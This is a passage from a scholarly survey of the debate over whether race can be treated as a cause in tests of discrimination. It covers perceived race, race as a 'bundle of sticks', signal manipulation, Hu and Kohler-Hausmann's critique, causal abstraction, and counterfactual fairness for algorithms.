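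These findings support the charge of neglect but give less support to the suggestion that the field depends on a biological view of race. The papers most often described race as a legally protected category (45%), while 10% mentioned observable differences and 3.3% mentioned ethnic origin. But researchers' descriptions of race may differ from what their methods assume, and Abdu and colleagues did not examine whether the papers treated race as a separable cause. A single author coded the papers, which all came from the early years of one conference, and the team does not claim that the results generalise.

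### Three ways to relocate the cause

Defenders of causal tests have mostly tried to show that discrimination can be studied without manipulating race itself. Two of the three main proposals are older than Hu's critique and responded to earlier doubts, such as Holland's, about whether race can be a cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) later numbered the premises of the modularity argument, which helps show how the proposals bear on Hu: (1) direct discrimination requires that race cause worse treatment, (2) a cause in a causal model must have modular effects, and (3) race, being socially constructed, does not have them.

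**Perceived race.** Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, in effect reject premise 1 by studying perceived race as the cause. This addresses two difficulties that Greiner (2007) had set out in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, using a famous study of race and the death penalty in Georgia. First, an experimenter cannot change a person's race, but can change how others perceive it. Second, if birth fixes race, almost everything a researcher can measure comes afterwards and may be an effect of race. A defendant's criminal record, for instance, might partly reflect earlier discrimination, so holding it constant could hide some of the effect of race. If the cause is instead the race a prosecutor perceives on opening the file, the record already exists by then, so the researcher can hold it constant.

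Studying perceived race narrows the questions researchers can answer. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, acknowledged that some questions involve no specific decision-maker, such as how a candidate's race affects an election. Perceived race also cannot simply replace race in a larger model, because an employer's perception of an applicant today does not explain why the applicant went to a worse school ten years ago. This is a serious limit for algorithms. A program that neither receives nor infers anyone's race would pass a test based on perceived race, yet it might still penalise Jamal for grades that a hostile school had lowered. Counterfactual fairness was meant to catch such cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later argued, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, that even tests of perceived race rest on a theory of what race is.

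**A bundle of sticks.** In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) challenge premise 3. They agree that race is socially constructed, but infer that researchers can separate it into elements such as skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status, some of which are easier to change than others. They recommend two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue, as the résumé study did. The other measures the effect of an element that varies within a single racial group, such as skin tone. In their teaching slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) call this approach a "partial solution" to the problem of manipulation. They say suitable elements can be changed but are closely tied to race, like the surname Washington, since about 90% of people with that name are Black.

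Hu could accept the whole list of elements and still dispute whether the effect of one stick is an effect of race. Suppose that moving to a neighbourhood with cleaner air improves everyone's health equally. Neighbourhood is one of the sticks, but it would be odd to call this improvement an effect of race. Sen and Wasow need to explain when an element acts as part of race, and the bundle metaphor does not explain this. If they answer that it depends on how the element combines with the others, they come close to Hu's position.

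**Signals of race.** *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) makes a similar criticism of the bundle. The names in the résumé study mattered because employers would take them as signals of race, and a name can signal race without being part of what race is. Weinberger keeps premise 1, since the effect of interest is still the effect of race, but denies that testing for this effect requires intervening on race itself, so premise 2, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use it, is no longer needed.

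The test involves a category C (here, race), a signal S that reliably tracks it (the applicant's name), and an outcome Y (whether the employer calls). A signal manipulation gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. An ordinary intervention would set S without regard to C, so the name would carry no information about race. In the signal manipulation, the researcher replaces "Jamal" with a name the applicant would plausibly have had if he were white, and sees whether the employer calls. The applicant's race never changes, so the researcher does not have to say what else about him would have changed with it.

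Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society values an original far more than a near-perfect copy, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on its price. But a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Although the price depends on a social convention, authenticity is still distinct from the label. Kohler-Hausmann had imagined a society in which common people step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. She had argued that testing the effect of a cape misses what being a Royal means. Weinberger grants that the test cannot explain the hierarchy but argues that it can still show whether people treat Royals differently on the pavement.

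If an employer rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that he is Black, Weinberger's account awkwardly implies that the applicant did not suffer racial discrimination, because the signal was false. Greiner and Rubin's approach depends instead on the employer's perception.

Weinberger also concedes much to Hu's side. In 2017 a theatre production restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the man playing Clinton less than Clinton herself. This does not rule out sexism, because people interpret a smile differently on a man and on a woman. A better test might also change the smile, then the tone of voice, and so on. Weinberger says that when the list of signals has no end, the claim that gender caused the reaction has no clear causal meaning. The method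 also does not separate race from class, since a researcher must already have distinguished the two to choose the signals.

Weinberger nevertheless argues against giving up causal tests altogether. The law often allows an employer to reject someone out of personal dislike. If nobody could distinguish changing an applicant's race from changing everything about the applicant, courts could not tell this dislike from racial discrimination. The argument shows how much the law would lose without the distinction, but not that the distinction can be drawn in every case.

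Algorithms are easier to test than debate audiences in one respect, because their inputs form a finite list. An auditor could change the name and postcode on Jamal's application and keep everything else the same. But the auditor would have to decide whether his school and his 3.7 grade average are qualifications or further signals of race, and Weinberger treats that as a normative question that can't be answered with the causal model.

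## Perceived race reconsidered and the causal abstraction reply, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, most researchers who estimated the effect of race on decisions took perceived race to be the cause, as Greiner and Rubin had recommended. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, published that December, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the perception of someone's race includes much of what researchers treat as separate information about the person.

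### What a prosecutor perceives

Their main example is a prosecutor who reads arrest files and decides whether to file charges. Researchers who study such decisions usually try to estimate

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)].

Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not. D is the race the prosecutor perceives, Black (b) or white (w). X stands for other features of the case, such as the number of prior arrests, and E is an average over cases. The formula compares decisions in two situations that are supposed to differ only in perceived race. Many researchers equate the result with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone worse because of race.

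Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that this approach combines two aims that can conflict: measuring the whole effect of perceiving race, and measuring discrimination. They quote Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, who wrote in 2023 that researchers control for many factors in the hope of tracing any remaining gap to race "as opposed to other dimensions, such as criminal record or socioeconomic status". If perceiving that someone is Black prompts beliefs about class or criminal record, these controls remove part of the effect that the researchers set out to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it implausible that perceiving race prompts no such beliefs, and cite studies in which distinctively Black names prompted beliefs about both. There may be a good moral reason to remove that part of the effect, such as a view that people with similar records deserve similar treatment. But then a moral view determines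 what counts as an effect of race, and researchers rarely state that view.

Suppose prosecutors charge 60% of Black arrestees and 50% of white ones when files omit criminal records, because they assume more of the Black arrestees have a record. When the files state that the arrestee has no record, they charge 42% and 40%. The 10-point and 2-point gaps are both effects of perceived race and, as in the wage example, the data cannot show which is the amount of discrimination. The dilemma is therefore mainly a problem for researchers who claim to have found *the* effect of race.

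Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate their own view with an imaginary anthropologist, Ursula, who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips, in either a pointed hat or a flat one, and records who screams. People shown the pointed hat see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself. The two scenes therefore differ in more than the hat, though Ursula might think otherwise.

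Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also draw on psychology, citing Kunda and Thagard (1996) for the finding that people are more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. Freeman and colleagues (2011) found that people more often categorised someone in high-status clothing as white and someone in low-status clothing as Black. So race affects how people interpret other features, and other features affect what race they perceive. But an ordinary causal model could represent both findings, the first as an interaction between race and behaviour and the second as an arrow from clothing to perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider "interaction" misleading because it suggests two separate meanings that then combine. They say that people don't read the word "effect" by reading "e" and having it interact with "ffect".

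### Identical files with different meanings

Kohler-Hausmann's earlier point about identical diplomas applies to arrest files too. Black people face a higher risk of arrest, so a clean record may impress a prosecutor more when the arrestee is Black. Or suppose that both arrests took place in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location surprising only for the white arrestee. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore rewrite the formula as

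E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)],

where DX is a single variable for, say, a clean record as the record of a Black person. They leave out the comma to show that the prosecutor takes in race and record together. A researcher with a stack of randomised files would still calculate the same number from either formula. The new notation changes what the number means.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to a 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates in similar cases. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging, and noted that their estimate excluded discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination also shapes what prosecutors believe about Black arrestees, so no statistical procedure can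 remove it from the perception of race.

Kohler-Hausmann had also reported a different pattern in 2022, in which prosecutors charged white people arrested for misdemeanours more often than Black people with the same arrest charges and number of prior arrests. The usual standard counts this as discrimination against white people. But prosecutors might have discounted some Black arrestees' prior arrests because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. Anyone who thinks this discounting is fair will not call the gap discrimination.

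Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible or misguided, and they do not dispute the moral conclusions many researchers have drawn from experiments such as the résumé study. They ask researchers to state and defend a theory of what race is and a theory of how people should treat one another given what race is. This position is more modest than the one they took in 2020.

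### Acting on a correlate of race

Many algorithms never receive anyone's race, so a theory of perception does not cover them. Hu addresses this problem in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, which grew out of a July 2022 talk of the same title. Hu asks when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race, and argues that attempts to answer by sorting the causal effects of race "fail to get off the ground". Hu's own answer builds on thick constructivism. Certain statistical regularities indicate the social position that defines a race, and society assigns people to that position because of physical traits. Hu concludes that acting on the correlations that make up this position "just is acting on the basis of race".

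For example, a lender that turns down applicants from certain postcodes would be acting on race if segregated housing is one of these regularities. Nobody would need to imagine what a Black applicant would have been like if white. But the proposal requires a way to tell which correlations make up race. If income and schooling do, then lenders act on race when they apply most ordinary lending rules, and the legal distinction between acting on race and using a neutral rule that harms one race more mostly disappears.

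The proposal may also miss some unfair rules. In the 2017 car insurer example, counterfactual fairness identifies the overcharge, but Hu's criterion would probably not count pricing by car colour as acting on race, because a taste for red cars is hardly part of a subordinate social position.

### Race as a summary of other attributes

Mossé and colleagues accept thick constructivism for the sake of argument and try to show that race can still be a cause. They set out their reply most fully in the August 2025 version of "Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction". They think the modularity problem arises because both sides assume that all the relevant variables must appear in one causal model. They call this the Single-Level Assumption and reject it.

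Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One model of the bird's behaviour lists exact shades, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise. A coarser model lists only red and blue. A single model with separate variables for colour and shade would violate modularity, because nobody can turn an object from red to blue and keep it crimson. Using two models avoids this problem, and an "alignment" links them by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

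The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if the alignment is causally consistent. This means that making a change in the detailed model and translating the result into the coarse one must give the same result as translating the change first and making it in the coarse model. The results agree here, since the bird stops pecking whether the object goes from crimson to cyan or from red to blue. If the bird pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, the alignment would fail, because knowing that an object was red would not be enough to predict a peck.

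For race, the detailed model contains attributes such as appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and work history, and the alignment comes from a theory of race. The philosopher Charles Mills, for instance, listed seven criteria, including bodily appearance, culture and self-identification. Changing a person's race then means changing enough of these attributes that they count as a member of another race. Race and its constituents still cannot vary independently, but no single model contains both.

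Mossé and colleagues apply the idea to the résumé study. Many different people could have the résumé with Greg's name on it, and most of them would be white. Most of those who could have Jamal's would be Black. If the alignments from people's attributes to race and to résumés are both consistent, then

P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé)).

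In that case, changing the name measures an effect of race itself.

Earlier defenders had replaced race with something easier to change, such as perceived race. Mossé and colleagues object that the same problem arises for perceived race, since perceiving race is closely connected to perceiving names and schooling. They also object that Weinberger must treat every troublesome attribute, including names, universities and social status, as a signal of race and not a part of it. That seems to leave only appearance and ancestry as parts of race, which is the thin view. Weinberger describes his analysis as compatible with social constructivism, and it is clearly compatible with the thin version.

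Mossé and colleagues also respond to Kohler-Hausmann's worry that changing the parts of race might change how they fit together. An experimenter who flooded a city with résumés from people named Jamal could alter what the name conveys there. They agree that an alignment can depend on how common an attribute is, but say that researchers can usually ignore this in small experiments, though not in sweeping policy changes. This supports the distinction between changing one person's race and changing a whole society.

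### Whether race has a consistent effect

Mossé and colleagues show that constitutive relations alone do not rule out causal models. Whether race is a useful cause in such a model depends on causal consistency, which they assume but do not claim to establish. They describe it as largely an empirical question. They note, for example, that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" would both change the applicant's most likely race, but might affect callbacks differently.

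The résumé study gives some reason for doubt, because a stronger résumé clearly helped applicants with white-sounding names. If the qualifications on a résumé are among the constituents of race, then employers treated white applicants differently depending on those constituents, so the alignment is not perfectly consistent. A modeller could add a second coarse variable for qualifications. But if the same schooling belonged to both variables, changing one could also change the other, and the modularity problem would return.

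Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, which requires the average effect of the constituents to be close to almost all of their individual effects. They say that how close it must be is partly a normative question.

Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, is more doubtful and recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause. One reason Tolbert gives is that race is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Researchers once studied how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but one type raises the risk and another lowers it, so the effect of a change in the total depends on the mix. Similarly, the category "Black" in American income data includes both recent Nigerian immigrants, who may have benefited from selective immigration policies, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States.

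Tolbert's other reason concerns positivity, the requirement that P(A = a | X = x) be above zero, which means that every combination of characteristics researchers hold fixed must include some people of each race. Segregation and poverty can leave almost nobody in some combinations. The problem is worse on Haslanger's theory of race, because the more fully a society excludes a group from privileged positions, the fewer comparable people there are. Tolbert answers the objection that researchers should not hold income or neighbourhood fixed, since these are effects of race, by arguing that on Haslanger's theory they also help to create and maintain race.

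Positivity is a problem mainly for studies of existing records. In an experiment, the researcher can create as many matching résumés as needed, although few real people may resemble some of them. A lack of overlap in some parts of a society also does not prevent comparisons in others. Tolbert acknowledges that some Black neighbourhoods are affluent and some white ones are poor.

Tolbert then helped test the abstraction approach on data. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, wrote that abstraction answers the modularity worry in theory but was "empirically untested". They used an algorithm that estimates likely outcomes for people with different characteristics and groups those with similar estimates. They applied it to a job-training experiment, an experiment with 3,347 people eligible for free newspaper subscriptions, and data on 11,348 census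 tracts. In the job-training data, the algorithm grouped people partly by age, and in a regression, training raised the incomes of older participants by $2,889 more than those of younger ones.

None of these tests constructed race from its parts. The racial make-up of the tracts was only one of several background characteristics. A more direct test would apply the algorithm to hiring decisions and see whether the groups it found resembled racial groups. If they cut across race, race would be a poor summary of what employers respond to. Such a test would be difficult because, as Huang and colleagues show, selection bias can appear in the algorithm's results as real differences in effects unless the treatment is randomised.

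Even a consistent alignment would not fully restore counterfactual fairness. The equation GPA = K + 0.2R, from the earlier example, puts race and grades in the same model. If grades are part of race, they belong in the detailed model and R belongs in the coarse one, so the equation can no longer be used. A modeller would have to choose new grades for Jamal's white counterpart, and the alignment requires only that the counterpart be white, so Greg, Greg1 and Greg2 all qualify. If schooling is part of race but grades are not, the detailed model can still include an equation for how schools affect grades, but the modeller would need to decide which school the counterpart attended.

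### Choosing the comparison

Mossé and colleagues call this the intervention identification problem. They describe an experiment in which a man and a woman with similar résumés interview for jobs, give similar answers, and both wear skirts and make-up. One could say that this isolates gender because everything else is the same, but one could also object that clothing norms are part of gender, so the man should wear a suit. Mossé and colleagues attribute a version of this objection to Hu's "Normative Facts and Causal Structure", then forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

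If all the variables had to be in one model, an experimenter who held clothing fixed would have to treat it as separate from gender. With two models, the experimenter can agree that clothing is part of gender and still hold it fixed to find out whether employers treat men who defy gender norms as well as women who follow them. This is an advance on the earlier debate, and it offers a way out of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2024 dilemma, since researchers can deliberately exclude part of the effect of race and give their moral reasons for doing so.

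Those reasons still have to come from outside the model. Although Jamal's résumé may describe an unusual group of Black applicants, Mossé and colleagues argue that comparing this group with similar white applicants can still be relevant if the two groups deserve similar treatment. To conclude that there is no discrimination, a researcher would have to make every comparison that matters morally. Mossé and colleagues largely agree with Hu that moral judgment is needed, but they disagree with her about whether this counts against causal models of discrimination in general or only against particular ones.

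Mossé and colleagues also try to bring Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's idea of constitutive explanation into the causal framework. Suppose a child named Oona may not watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. Similarly, in "attribute discrimination", a person would have been treated better if her race had been different. In "norm discrimination", she would have been treated better if race itself had been constituted differently, which Mossé and colleagues represent by changing the alignment.

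This gives constitutive explanation some of the formal structure that the 2020 paper did not provide. But a researcher who changes which attributes make up a race would still need further equations to work out how employers would behave in a society with different norms.

### Other replies of 2025 and 2026

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test that varies unjust social processes instead of race. For example, redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to residents of certain areas, helps to explain why postcodes carry information about race. The test considers how such injustice affects a postcode's value as evidence. According to the paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's critique "no longer applies", because the test does not require anyone to isolate race. The paper anticipates the objection that unjust structures affect everything, so nobody could remove them while holding other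 things constant. This objection is serious because removing redlining from a society is the kind of large social change against which Hu's argument is strongest.

*Which Effect of Race?* (2026) questions the assumption, which it attributes to Kohler-Hausmann and to Sen and Wasow, that a causal effect must compare cases that are otherwise equal. If the assumption is false, Kohler-Hausmann has less reason to reject the causal account of discrimination, and Sen and Wasow have less reason to split race into elements. Counterfactual fairness already partly departs from the assumption, since everything downstream of race changes along with race. Modellers would still have to decide which differences to include.

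Researchers continue to use models with a separate variable for race. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) divides the effect of a "race change" on a score for the risk of reoffending into three components. The direct effect excludes any influence of race through prior convictions or arrests. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) builds on work by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, who unified methods for dividing disparities into admissible and inadmissible parts. The paper describes path-specific fairness as allowing institutions to decide which paths are admissible. This acknowledges that someone must choose the paths, but a bank that chose them for its own lending algorithm would be setting the standard used to judge that algorithm.

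In the abstract of *Racial difference and difference-making*, an April 2026 talk at the University of Massachusetts, Hu (2026) describes a tension between defining races by their social differences and comparing people who are "otherwise equal". Hu's stated aim is to see how researchers might resolve it "without giving up on the scientific project of causal inquiry about race".
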